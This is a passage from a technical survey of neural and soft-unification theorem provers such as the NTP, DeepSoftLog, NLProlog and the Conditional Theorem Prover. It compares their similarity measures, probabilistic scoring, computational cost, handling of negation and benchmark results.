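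Multiplying the scores removes the conflict. The detour scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the direct match, so a score of 0.25 for white and black satisfies product-transitivity. Maene and De Raedt also prove that a similarity is reflexive, symmetric and product-transitive exactly when it has the form e⁻ᵈ for some distance d. For a similarity score s, the distance is d = −ln s, which turns products into sums and product-transitivity into the triangle inequality. White and grey are then 0.69 apart, as are grey and black, while white and black are 1.39 apart, with grey halfway along the line between them.

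Their comparison of five systems includes Lifted Relational Neural Networks (LRNN), which turn a fuzzy logic program into a neural network, and their own system, DeepSoftLog:

| Requirement | Bousi~Prolog | WHIRL | NTP | LRNN | DeepSoftLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| No gain from detours | Depends on settings | No | No | No | Yes |
| Terms in between | Depends on settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
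| Signal for every proof | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Bousi~Prolog and WHIRL were never meant to learn their similarities, so the last row is no criticism of them.

### DeepSoftLog

The NTP already computed similarity as e⁻ᵈ. DeepSoftLog's main change is to treat each similarity as the probability that two terms match, and to replace the minimum and maximum with the rules of probability. DeepSoftLog extends ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts can have probabilities. Each uncertain fact is true or false independently of the others, and each combination of these truth values is a possible world. The probability of a question is the total probability of the worlds in which it has a proof.

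In a talk on the system, Maene and De Raedt use a photograph, which a neural network has turned into a vector, and ask whether the thing in it is in France. The program has the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and Paris is in France, and a rule that location is transitive. Three of the proofs are:

| Proof | Matches needed | Score by the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First fact alone | photo with eiffel_tower (0.9), france with paris (0.5) | 0.5 |
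| Second fact alone | photo with paris (0.6) | 0.6 |
| The rule and both facts | photo with eiffel_tower (0.9) | 0.9 |

The NTP returns 0.9, the highest of the three scores, and an update would move only the embeddings of the photo and the tower. The probability calculation has to account for a match that two of the proofs share. Whenever the first proof works, the photo matches the tower, so the rule's proof works too. The question therefore holds if the photo matches the tower or Paris, which has a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. Treating the three proofs as independent would have given 0.98. The probability depends on both of the photo's matches, so training on it adjusts both. It doesn't depend on the match between france and paris, because that match never affects whether the question holds here.

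The programmer decides which terms have embeddings by marking them with a tilde, and all other terms match exactly. DeepSoftLog can't mark predicates, but there is a simple way round this, which is to make the predicate an argument:

```
r(~fatherOf, abe, homer)
r(~parentOf, homer, bart)
r(~grandfatherOf, X, Y)  if  r(~fatherOf, X, Z) and r(~parentOf, Z, Y)
```

With the distances from the previous section, the NTP had six proofs of grandpaOf(Q, bart), four of which matched one family member with another. Here the people's names are unmarked, so only two proofs remain. One gives Abe with a score of 0.90, and the other gives Homer with a score of 0.30 by matching parentOf with grandpaOf. The marks remove the confusions between people without doing any harm, because someone knew that those names were reliable.

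Marked terms have vectors of length 1, and DeepSoftLog measures the angle between them:

$$s(x, y) = \exp\left(-\lambda \arccos \lvert E(x) \cdot E(y) \rvert\right)$$

E(x) is the vector for x, and the constant λ sets how low a score can go. Because of the absolute value, similarity is lowest when two vectors are at a right angle, not when they point in opposite directions. A vector has only one opposite, but a space with many dimensions can hold many vectors at nearly right angles to each other, so many symbols can all be unlike one another.

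DeepSoftLog's guarantee of equivalence covers only programs that are equivalent after translation into ProbLog, which Maene and De Raedt use to define what a program means. In the translation, "x matches y" becomes an ordinary uncertain fact, and programs A and B are not equivalent. If s(a, b) is 0.25, the lowest value that product-transitivity allows, program A still has one way to prove eq(a, b), with a probability of 0.25. Program B has three, each with a probability of 0.25, and together they give 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58. The similarities are transitive as numbers, but in a world where a and b both match c, a may still fail to match b. Probabilities therefore make the score consistent with the translated program but don't restore every property of equality.

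### Results on Countries

Maene and De Raedt tested DeepSoftLog on the Countries tasks with the same rule templates, embedding size and training objective as the NTP. The scores are again areas under the precision-recall curve, and DeepSoftLog's are averages over ten runs. Two of the other systems are based on the NTP. The Greedy NTP searches less exhaustively, and the Conditional Theorem Prover learns rules without templates.

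| System | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|
| NTP | 87.40 ± 11.7 | 56.68 ± 17.6 |
| Greedy NTP | 90.82 ± 0.88 | 87.70 ± 4.79 |
| Conditional Theorem Prover | 91.81 ± 1.07 | 94.78 ± 0.0 |
| MINERVA | 92.36 ± 2.41 | 95.10 ± 1.2 |
| DeepSoftLog | 97.67 ± 0.98 | 97.90 ± 1.00 |

DeepSoftLog had the best average on both tasks, and its results varied far less between runs than the NTP's did. To find out why, Maene and De Raedt changed one component at a time and repeated S2. When they replaced probabilities with the minimum and maximum, the score fell from 97.67 to 23.73, not much better than a random ranking. When they used a Gaussian similarity, which depends on the square of the distance, it fell to 28.33. With a Gaussian, a detour through an intermediate point can score higher than a direct match. For three points in a row, one unit apart, matching the outer two directly gives a score of e⁻⁴, or 0.02,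 while going through the middle point gives e⁻¹ × e⁻¹, or 0.14.

The size of these drops is hard to interpret because the NTP also uses the minimum and reached 87.40 on the same task. The comparison shows that the minimum fails with DeepSoftLog's other settings, which may suit probabilities better. As with the NTP, DeepSoftLog's success on Countries doesn't show that it can handle mismatched names.

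Other evidence supports the explanation that the minimum gives training too little information. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) took logical formulas from three years of a solver competition and compared the exact gradient of each formula's probability with the gradients from faster approximations. It measured cosine similarity, where 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction. The minimum averaged between 0.09 and 0.11, because it gives a gradient to only one variable. The product, which treats the parts of a formula as independent, averaged between 0.54 and 0.64. But neither the product nor any other fast approximation could reliably train on an easier subset of the formulas.

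### The cost of exact probabilities

Finding the minimum and maximum takes little computation because a prover can update them as it goes. To compute a probability, it must work out which proofs share matches, and n uncertain matches give 2ⁿ possible worlds. Software can often avoid listing them all, but the problem is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Maene and colleagues point out that even approximating the probability with guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard.

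*DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) timed DeepSoftLog on a task where a program learns to read handwritten digits from the sums of pairs of numbers. Training took 880 minutes for four-digit numbers and 1,325 minutes for 15-digit numbers, and had not finished after 24 hours for 100-digit numbers. The time limit matters here, because Maene and De Raedt did report a result for 100-digit numbers, with 25.6 percent of the sums right. The paper by Jiao and colleagues also reports that DeepSoftLog could not scale to two larger knowledge bases, one of family relations and one from WordNet.

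A prover can save time by keeping only the k best proofs. But training then ignores the others, which brings back the problem that de Jong and Sha found in the NTP, where a direct match displaces the right rule. Graphics processors can speed up part of the work. *KLay* (2024) rearranges the calculations to run efficiently on them, but it ran out of time on four-digit numbers in Jiao and colleagues' test.

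DeepProofLog took 25 minutes for four digits and 106 minutes for 100 digits. It achieves this speed partly by changing what the probability measures. A neural network chooses each step of a proof at random, with some steps more likely than others, and the score is the probability that this process ends in a proof. The score therefore describes how the prover behaves rather than how likely the facts are to be true.

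### How error grows along a proof

Suppose that a proof needs ten inexact matches, each with a score of 0.9. The minimum gives the proof 0.9 and the product gives it 0.35. If we take 0.9 as the probability that a match is right, each number is correct under a different assumption:

- If the matches all go wrong in the same tenth of cases, the proof is right in the other nine tenths, so the minimum is correct.
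- If they go wrong independently, the product is correct.
- If each goes wrong in a different tenth of cases, one of them is always wrong, and the proof is never right.

The probability of a conjunction therefore depends on more than the probabilities of its parts, but we can always compute a lower limit for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a theorem that the uncertainty of a validly derived conclusion (1 minus its probability) is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The last column below shows the resulting limit for matches that score 0.9. The Łukasiewicz t-norm gives the same values.

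| Matches | Minimum | Product | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 |

Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if each premise has an uncertainty of ε and the conclusion needs all of them, 1/ε premises are enough to remove any guarantee about the conclusion. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it looks like pure logic but is justified only by the assumption that errors are independent.

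That assumption is doubtful for embeddings. If training has put the vector for grandpaOf in the wrong place, every match that uses it is suspect, and a model that confuses fathers with parents will probably confuse mothers with parents too. When errors tend to occur together, the true figure lies between the product and the minimum.

Adams and Levine's remedy is redundancy. In their example, 629 of 1,000 people in a telephone survey say they are Democrats. Concluding that exactly 629 are Democrats requires every report to be right, but the conclusion that at least 600 are still holds if a few reports are wrong. A second proof of the same fact protects a prover in a similar way. Two independent proofs with scores of 0.35 have a combined score of 1 − 0.65², or about 0.58, though the gain shrinks if they rely on the same matches.

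The choice also affects which answer scores highest. In the grandpaOf example, matching the question directly with a fatherOf fact scored 0.41. Under the product, that single bad match would beat a proof with ten matches at 0.9. Under the minimum, the longer proof would win, but so would a proof with a hundred matches at 0.9, some of which are almost certainly wrong. Logic doesn't determine which rule to use, and a programmer can choose either. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) switches the same logic between probabilistic and fuzzy rules by changing a few lines of code.

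### Is the score a probability of truth?

A score of 0.9 is a good estimate of the probability of truth if about 90 percent of the answers with that score are true. We can't check this from the Countries results, because they depend only on the order of the answers. If we squared every final score, 0.9 would become 0.81 and the results would be the same.

Training pushes scores towards frequencies in the training batches. The NTP's batches contain four made-up statements for every real one, and some of the made-up ones may be true. Users are unlikely to ask about true and false statements in those proportions, so someone would have to check the scores against users' questions and adjust them.

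It is also unclear what uncertainty a match score expresses. A probability of 0.9 makes sense for abe and abraham_simpson, who either are the same man or aren't. It makes less sense for fatherOf and parentOf, which scored 0.61. Every father is a parent and some parents are not fathers, so we already know the two relations differ. In such cases the score measures similarity, but applying the rules of probability to it treats it as the chance that the two symbols mean the same thing.

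Even an accurate probability for each match would not give the probability of the conclusion, because the proof can fail while the conclusion is true for another reason. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (Tammet, 2026) makes this distinction for GK, a prover that matches terms exactly but accepts uncertain facts and rules. GK's numbers measure how much support the available proofs provide, and Tammet doesn't present them as probabilities of truth.

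The wording of a program can also easily affect GK's scores. If a user enters "A and B" with a confidence of 0.81, GK splits it into two statements and gives each a confidence of 0.9, the square root of 0.81. A proof that needs only A then has a confidence of 0.9. Entering the same uncertain statement twice makes GK count it as two sources of evidence, although the repetition adds nothing logically.

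### What happens under negation

Until now, looser matching could only add conclusions. Once a rule contains "not", it can also remove them. Take this program:

```
allergicTo(abe, penicillin)
mayTake(X, D)  if  not allergicTo(X, D)
```

Prolog treats "not q" as true if it can't find a proof of q. It also matches names exactly, so if Abraham Simpson's penicillin allergy is recorded under a different name, Prolog finds no allergy for abraham_simpson. It then wrongly concludes that he may take penicillin, which is dangerous.

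With probabilities, "not q" holds in the worlds where q has no proof, as *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) explains. The probability of "not q" is therefore 1 minus that of q. If abe and abraham_simpson match with a probability of 0.9, mayTake(abraham_simpson, penicillin) gets a probability of only 0.1, a clear improvement. But if Homer's vector has a similarity of 0.5 to Abe's, the probability that Homer may take penicillin also drops to 0.5, although he has no allergy.

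Long proofs cause a more serious problem. Suppose that the allergy follows only through ten matches at 0.9. Their product is 0.35, so the program gives 0.65 to the statement that the patient may take the drug. That 0.65 comes entirely from the length of the proof and is no evidence that the drug is safe. Approximation has a similar effect, because a prover that skips some proofs to save time may underestimate the probability of an allergy. In most proofs an underestimate is the safer error, but under "not" it raises the score for giving the drug.

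Tammet avoids this by not counting missing support for a statement as support for its opposite. GK reports four numbers: support for a statement, support against it, conflict and ignorance. The allergy would have 0.35 in support and 0.65 in ignorance, so a rule that required evidence of no allergy would not apply.

When there is explicit evidence both for and against a fact, a system's designers must also choose how to combine it. In one of Tammet's examples, the confidence is 0.5 that a is a bird, 0.5 that it isn't, and 0.9 that birds fly. ProbLog gives 0.45 for "a flies" if it ignores the contrary evidence, and 0.225 if the rule also requires that evidence to be absent. GK cancels the two sides before applying the rule, and gives 0. Each answer is correct under its own conventions, so a user has to know those conventions to interpret the number.

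### A readable proof with a false match

Rocktäschel and Riedel aimed partly to make predictions that people could interpret, and a soft prover can print every proof it finds. Marra and colleagues give an example of such a proof. Given the fact mother(an, bob) and the question child(bob, an), the NTP can prove child(bob, an) in one step by matching child with mother, bob with an, and an with bob.

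The conclusion is true, since Bob is An's child, but the matches used to reach it are wrong. No mother is a child of her own child, and An isn't Bob. A sound proof would use the rules that mothers are parents and that "child" is the inverse of "parent". The soft proof only happens to reach the same answer. Using just the two matches between people, the program could also wrongly conclude from mother(an, bob) that Bob is An's mother.

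This proof accurately explains that the program got its answer because certain vectors were close together, but it gives no reason to believe the answer. A reader who accepts the facts and rules of an exact proof has to accept its conclusion, whereas a soft proof also relies on each match as an extra premise, such as "mother means child", that nobody put in the knowledge base. If the program prints the matches with their scores, a reader can at least spot this premise and reject the proof, which a link predictor doesn't allow.

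Probabilities make this kind of checking harder because a score can combine many proofs. Ten independent proofs that score 0.2 each give a combined score of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. A reader who looked at only one of them would see a weak argument for a confident conclusion, and would have to judge the other nine to find out whether the confidence was justified.

### Graded evidence

Defenders of soft matching can reply that exact proofs are often less reliable than they seem. If a program extracted its facts from text and a fifth of them are wrong, conclusions proved from those facts can inherit the errors and still be treated as certain. Defenders can argue that when the evidence is uncertain, even a rough score reflects that uncertainty better than no score.

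*On LLM-generated Logic Programs and their Inference Execution Methods* (2025) applies this approach to facts generated by language models. When a question matches no stored sentence exactly, the program accepts the nearest sentences by embedding as "good enough" if they fall within a set distance. This is reasonable when several runs of a model have stated the same fact in different words. In one example, the name Alice retrieves Lewis Carroll because the two are associated. This helps someone searching for an author, but a prover that treated Alice and Carroll as the same person would soon derive false conclusions.

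The reply is a good argument for uncertain facts, but they don't require soft matching. ProbLog and GK attach numbers to statements and still compare names exactly. Maene and De Raedt translate every soft match into such a statement and conclude that learned matches and learned facts are essentially interchangeable. A proof can therefore include the closeness of two names as an uncertain premise. A programmer who writes that premise as a rule with a probability can also make it one-way, like the rule from fatherOf to parentOf.

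## Soft matching over large knowledge bases and text

Programmers can write one-way rules only for the pairs of names they think of. A soft prover considers every pair, so it can find matches that nobody foresaw, but this makes it slow. Exact matching rules out most branches of a search at the first comparison. When every symbol matches every other to some degree, almost no branch fails, so the prover has to follow nearly all of them.

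### Counting the branches

Prolog found one proof of grandfatherOf(Q, bart), and the Neural Theorem Prover (NTP) found six proofs of grandpaOf(Q, bart), two directly from facts and four through the rule.

In general, suppose that every goal matches n facts and one rule with two conditions. Let P(d) be the number of proofs up to depth d, where depth 1 means a direct match with a fact and each further level allows one more layer of rules. Then

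$$P(1) = n, \qquad P(d) = n + P(d-1)^2$$

| Facts that match each goal | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 12,110 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | about 10¹² |

In a knowledge base of a thousand facts, exact matching might leave two candidates for each goal, as in the first row, while soft matching leaves all thousand. At a million proofs per second, a soft search to depth 3 would take more than eleven days to answer one question. A proof in the NTP can't use the same rule twice, but three rules of this shape are still enough to exceed the last figure.

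Real knowledge bases can be far larger. Freebase, a collection of general knowledge, has over 637 million facts, according to Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues (2019) in *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language*. They found that the NTP ran out of memory on knowledge bases a fraction of that size.

### Searching only the nearest facts

Their Greedy NTP can search fewer facts because the NTP reports only the score of its best proof. Similarity falls as distance grows, so the best fact for a goal should be its nearest neighbour. The Greedy NTP uses an existing program for finding nearest neighbours among millions of vectors to fetch a few facts for each goal. It selects rules the same way, keeping only those whose heads are close to the goal. If it keeps ten facts, the search shrinks from the size in the last row of the table to the size in the middle row.

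The nearest fact isn't always the best one, though. Suppose the three items of one fact are each at a distance of 0.5 from the goal, and another fact has distances of 0, 0 and 0.7. The second fact is nearer overall (0.70 against 0.87), but its worst match is worse, so the NTP, which takes the minimum similarity, scores the first fact higher. Keeping several neighbours makes this mistake less likely.

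Ties cause more trouble. To answer grandpaOf(Q, bart), the program must first find a fact that matches fatherOf(Q, Z), and every fatherOf fact matches it perfectly. If there are 300 of them and the program keeps ten, it has about a 3 percent chance of keeping the one about Abe and Homer. Prolog would try all 300. The problem is smaller when the query is a complete statement such as grandpaOf(abe, bart), because the first condition then mentions Abe. Most tests of the Greedy NTP used queries of this kind.

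Minervini and colleagues also found that an evaluation error had inflated the NTP's published scores on three knowledge bases. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank. In the last column, each unknown predicate in a rule is a weighted average of known predicates instead of a free vector.

| | NTP, as published | NTP, corrected | Greedy NTP | Greedy NTP, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.719 | 0.759 |
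| Nations | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.658 | 0.645 |
| UMLS | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.841 | 0.857 |

The plain NTP was therefore much weaker on Kinship than it had seemed. The error was in the evaluation Rocktäschel and Riedel used, so it also casts doubt on their comparison of NTPλ with ComplEx on these three datasets. The Countries scores did not change.

The greedy version could also handle a part of Freebase with 91,638 facts. On test facts that follow from known rules, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.977, compared with 0.887 for ComplEx, even though it had to learn the rules itself. On the other test facts, it did slightly worse than ComplEx, scoring 0.313 against 0.329. The prover's advantage came from chaining facts, and looser matching of names didn't help it outperform ComplEx where no rule applied.

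Some of its proofs are odd. For example, it proved that the Congo is part of Africa from the fact that the Congo is an African country and a rule that a thing is part of the kind it belongs to. The proof, which scored 0.787, required treating the kind "African country" as Africa itself.

Minervini and colleagues came close to testing mismatched names directly when they replaced some of the facts in Countries with phrases that people had written, such as "UK is neighbouring with Ireland". They treated the words between the two place names as a new predicate. In one version, each phrase got its own vector, unrelated to its wording. In the other, each phrase's vector was the average of its word vectors, so similar phrases started close together. The second version ranked answers more accurately, especially when phrases had replaced many facts.

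This is evidence that learned similarity can connect different names for a relation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of soft matching, because the program also learned rules from phrases to predicates, and exact matching can use such rules too. Averaging word vectors also ignores word order, so "X is the parent of Y" and "Y is the parent of X" get the same vector although they mean opposite things. This problem mostly doesn't show up in Countries, because if X neighbours Y, then Y neighbours X.

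### Generating rules from the goal

The Greedy NTP drops rules whose heads are far from the goal, and a rule that it drops gets no training. The Conditional Theorem Prover (CTP), by Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, avoids searching through a list of rules. A small neural network takes the goal's predicate and writes a rule for it. If x is the vector of that predicate, the simplest version computes the three predicates of the rule as

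$$\#i = W_i x + b_i \qquad (i = 1, 2, 3)$$

and puts them into the template "#1(X, Y) if #2(X, Z) and #3(Z, Y)". Training adjusts the numbers in each W and b. A small change in x changes the rule only slightly, so if grandpaOf and grandfatherOf have similar vectors, they get similar rules. On Nations, the CTP wrote two rules for each goal, where the NTP had to try sixty.

The drawback is that the number of rules per goal is fixed in advance, so the system will miss some proofs when a relation needs more. The rules are also harder to inspect, since they exist only as the output of a network. A second version restricts the output to mixtures of known predicates. A third stores a list of rules that a user can read and learns which to use for each goal.

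The main test was CLUTRR (Sinha et al., 2019), a collection of puzzles about family relations. Each puzzle gives a chain of relations, for example that one person is the child of a second, who is the sibling of a third. The program has to name the relation between the two people at the ends. It trains on chains of two to four relations, or only two and three, and then has to solve chains of up to ten. The CTP received the relations as a labelled graph rather than as text.

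All three versions learned the training puzzles almost perfectly in fewer than 300 steps, but the Greedy NTP never did, even after careful tuning. Minervini and colleagues suggest that its hard cut-off was the cause, which fits de Jong and Sha's finding that a prover can't learn from proofs it doesn't update. On longer chains, the CTP was more accurate than the rival neural networks, most of which did well with one or two extra relations and then declined quickly. An LSTM, an older kind of network for reading sequences, came closest to the CTP.

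The learned rules include sensible ones, such as "a child's child is a grandchild." Another is "a partner's child is one's own child," which works for the puzzles but not for every real family. It would give the wrong answer to the earlier question about whose genes a child has.

These results show good performance on chaining, but they don't test how the CTP handles differences in vocabulary, because the graphs use nine relation labels consistently. Other methods soon overtook the CTP. *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) reports that its own rule learner did better, particularly on long chains, and that another, R5, did better still. *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers* (2021) introduced a neural network that keeps a vector for each pair of people, has no explicit proofs, and beat its baselines by wide margins.

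A newer network of this type has essentially solved the graph version. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, reports that it learned exactly the benchmark's 62 rules and correctly answered all 826 test puzzles with five to ten relations. But the test puzzles influenced its design, because Mohsenvand scored four earlier versions on them. Puzzles that aren't simple chains are still hard for older networks. In *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025), Edge Transformers' accuracy was about 0.9 on the easiest test set and at most 0.11 on the hardest ones.

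### Sentences as predicates

The CTP needs someone to turn a story into a graph first. Weber, Minervini and colleagues (2019), in *NLProlog*, tried to avoid that step by letting whole sentences serve as predicates. Their program finds the named people, places and things in a sentence, and makes a fact from each pair. The sentence "Socrates was born in Athens and his father was Sophronicus" gives three facts:

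| First argument | Predicate | Second argument |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates | ENT1 was born in ENT2 and his father was Sophronicus | Athens |
| Socrates | ENT1 was born in Athens and his father was ENT2 | Sophronicus |
| Athens | Socrates was born in ENT1 and his father was ENT2 | Sophronicus |

Two sentences are rarely identical, so exact matching would rarely find a match in text. NLProlog instead represents each predicate as a vector, computed by a pretrained sentence encoder followed by a small network that NLProlog trains. It then searches for proofs by weak unification, combining the similarity scores within each proof by taking their minimum or product.

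The rules come from templates with three shapes, two copies of each:

```
#1(X, Y)  if  #2(X, Y)
#1(X, Y)  if  #2(Y, X)
#1(X, Z)  if  #2(X, Y) and #3(Y, Z)
```

With the third shape, the program can learn that someone born in a city was also born in the country that contains it. If another sentence places Athens in Greece, it can answer "Greece" when asked where Socrates was born. The second shape swaps the arguments. Relating parentOf to childOf requires this swap, and a similarity score can't provide it.

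For each training question there is a list of candidate answers, one of them correct. If p(c) is the score of the best proof of candidate c, and a is the right answer, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(a) - \log\left(1 - \max_{c \neq a} p(c)\right)$$

Training therefore raises the score of the right answer and lowers that of the highest-scoring wrong one. As in the NTP, each answer's score depends only on its best proof.

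Questions and rules use one set of predicate vectors, and facts use another. Weber and colleagues explain that a question with the predicate "parent" could mean either "X is the parent of Y" or "X has parent Y", so the same word may need a different vector in a fact. Separate vectors could also allow one-way matching, even though cosine similarity is symmetric. If the question vector of parentOf is close to the fact vector of fatherOf, but the question vector of fatherOf is far from the fact vector of parentOf, a fatherOf fact can answer a parentOf question but not the reverse. However, a predicate is no longer certain to match itself, because a question and a fact that use it no longer share a vector. The experiments didn't test one-way matching, since each data set asked about only one relation.

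### When unrelated means 0.5

NLProlog gets a score between 0 and 1 by rescaling the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$s(a, b) = \frac{1 + \cos(a, b)}{2}$$

| Angle | Cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

Two vectors at a right angle score 0.5, even though they have nothing in common. The experiments used 0.5 as the threshold, which excluded only pairs more than 90 degrees apart. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that two names are half similar, or that there is an even chance they mean the same thing.

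The rescaling can also score an indirect match higher than a direct one. Suppose a and b are 60 degrees apart, as are b and c, while a and c are 120 degrees apart. Matching a with c directly scores 0.25 and fails. Going through b scores 0.75 under the minimum and 0.56 under the product, so it passes under both. These effects need not hurt a program that only ranks candidate answers, because training raises the right answer's score and lowers the wrong ones' scores whatever the scale. They matter if someone wants to use the score to decide whether an answer is true.

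A fixed threshold of 0.5 would leave a huge number of branches to search, so NLProlog raises the threshold as it finds better proofs. Once it finds a proof with score S, it abandons any branch whose score falls below S. Further matches can never raise a branch's score, so no abandoned branch could have become the best proof.

The grandpaOf example shows the effect, if we start with a threshold of 0 and use the earlier similarities. The program tries the lines in order:

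| Branch | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 directly | 0.41 | Proof, so the threshold rises to 0.41 |
| Line 2 directly | 0.30 | Abandoned |
| Line 3, then 1 and 1 | 0.45 | Proof, so the threshold rises to 0.45 |
| Line 3, then 1 and 2 | 0.90 | Proof, so the threshold rises to 0.90 |
| Line 3, then 2 | 0.61 so far | Abandoned, along with two possible proofs |

Unlike the Greedy NTP's cut-off, this one can't lose the best proof, provided that proof scores above the initial threshold. It does lose the other proofs, which a system such as DeepSoftLog would need to calculate a probability. It also saves little time until the program finds a good proof. Weber and colleagues call the cut-off crucial for searching their data.

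### How well NLProlog answered questions

Weber and colleagues tested NLProlog on questions that often require facts from several documents. The MedHop questions ask which drug interacts with a given one. The WikiHop questions are about general knowledge, and the team used those for four relations. They compared NLProlog with BiDAF and FastQA, two neural networks that answer questions about a text, and with a version of each that could choose from the list of candidate answers. The table shows the percentage of development questions each system answered correctly. The last two columns show NLProlog without rules and NLProlog without the small network that adjusts the vectors of people, places and things.

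| Questions | Best other program | NLProlog | No rules | No adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedHop | 52.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 37.1 |
| Publisher | 75.9 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 68.5 |
| Developer | 69.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 41.4 |
| Country | 66.5 | 77.8 | 74.2 | 72.2 |
| Record label | 78.1 | 79.5 | 74.9 | 64.7 |

NLProlog did at least as well as the other systems on everything except MedHop's hidden test set, but some of the tests were small. It led by four questions out of 54 on publishers and four out of 283 on record labels. Only its lead on countries, 22 out of 194 WikiHop questions, is both large and based on a fair number of questions. On MedHop's hidden test set, its accuracy dropped to 29.3 percent, which was 6.1 points above FastQA but 18.5 points below BiDAF. Nobody could find out why because the test questions are secret.

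In the last two columns, rules made no difference on two of the five sets and less than five points' difference on the others. Adjusting the vectors of individual things mattered much more. In one proof, the program placed the Oktyabrsky concert hall in Russia by matching the hall with Saint Petersburg, the city it stands in. This works for a question about countries, since a building and its city are in the same country, but it would give wrong answers about founding dates.

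Wrong matches of this kind were also the most common error. Weber and colleagues examined 55 questions that another program had answered correctly and NLProlog had not. In 49 percent of them, NLProlog matched the wrong things, for example by choosing a record label from the artist's own country. In another 22 percent, it found the right things, but the sentence didn't express the required relation. In 25 percent, its answer was correct but differed from the official one.

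NLProlog's accuracy rose by 3.1 points on WikiHop questions for which all annotators agreed that the text contained the answer, while the other two programs' accuracy fell by more than 3 points. NLProlog may have relied less than they did on coincidences between questions and texts.

### Five hundred false synonyms

A strict fixed threshold can solve the speed problem on its own. If each name matches only a few others, most branches fail early, as they do in Prolog. But a large vocabulary contains so many pairs that even a very low error rate lets in many false matches.

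A thousand predicates form 499,500 pairs. If a program wrongly accepts 0.1 percent of them as synonyms, it adds about 500 false pairs, and each predicate has one false synonym on average. If the vocabulary also contains 100 true pairs and the program finds them all, five out of six accepted pairs are wrong, even though the program classified 99.9 percent of all pairs correctly. The error rate would have to be below one in 499,500 for the expected number of false pairs to be less than one.

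The problem is worse for names of individuals. The part of Freebase that the Greedy NTP used has 9,738 of them, which form about 47 million pairs. The same error rate would produce about 47,000 false matches, so each individual would be confused with nearly ten others on average.

False matches can also form chains. If errors fell at random at a rate of 0.2 percent, a standard result on random graphs implies that these chains would connect about 800 of the 1,000 predicates. In a table that is transitive under the minimum, those predicates would become a single class of synonyms. Real errors tend to involve related names, so the true group might be smaller, but related names are also the most likely to be compared in a proof.

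Taking a fixed number of neighbours has a different weakness, because it returns that many even for a name with no synonym. A program that keeps one neighbour for each of 1,000 predicates accepts 1,000 matches, however bad they are. Using both limits is probably best, since that at least bounds the number of matches and rejects the worst.

### Soft matching at the facts

Softlog, which Paul Tarau presents in *On LLM-generated Logic Programs and their Inference Execution Methods*, limits soft matching to stored sentences, and its rules still match exactly. Each query sets the number of neighbours to fetch and the largest distance to accept. The paper's example asks what happens if you do not know where you go, with these set to 3 and 0.70. The query returns two quotations, one by Yogi Berra at a distance of 0.59 and one by Lewis Carroll at 0.67. Both are good matches, since they are about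 not knowing where you are going, but a threshold of 0.65 would have excluded the second.

Softlog saves each match as an ordinary rule from the sentence to the question. A user can then add these rules to the program and get the same answers without embeddings, or delete any that look wrong. Tarau also suggests converting the distances into probabilities for ProbLog. The system is a proof of concept with a handful of quotations, and Tarau doesn't test it on a benchmark.

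Even good soft matching can't supply a fact that is missing from the knowledge base. *Conversational Neuro-Symbolic Commonsense Reasoning* (Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes CORGI, a prover for commands that give a condition, an action and a goal, such as a request to be woken early if it snows overnight so as to get to work on time. CORGI has to prove that the action achieves the goal and, in the process, find what the speaker left unstated, in this case that the snow matters only if there is enough to slow traffic. It uses learned vectors to handle differences in wording, but its knowledge base had so many gaps that it also had to ask users for missing steps. With their help, it found proofs for up to 45 percent of the commands in the study.

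### Competition from language models

Neural theorem provers are still used. In *AGEL-Comp*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) use one to check a language model's plans. They write that it gives a "provable guarantee" of a plan's validity relative to what the system has learned about its world. This claim is too strong for a prover that accepts inexact matches, because a plan can pass when two different actions have similar vectors. They also describe such provers as computationally intensive.

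Language models now perform best on family puzzles written as text, and the best results come from combining them with exact rules. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, tested five models on CLUTRR's stories in three ways. In the first, the model reasoned alone. In the second, it only extracted the facts, and a program combined them using a list of rules, such as that a father's sister is an aunt. In the third, the model reasoned in steps, and the program replaced any step that broke a rule before letting the model continue. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for chains of eight to ten relations.

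| Model | Alone | Facts plus rules | Corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7 | 33.5 | 42.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.4 | 42.2 | 62.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 19.1 | 46.7 | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.9 | 66.8 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 69.5 | 75.1 |

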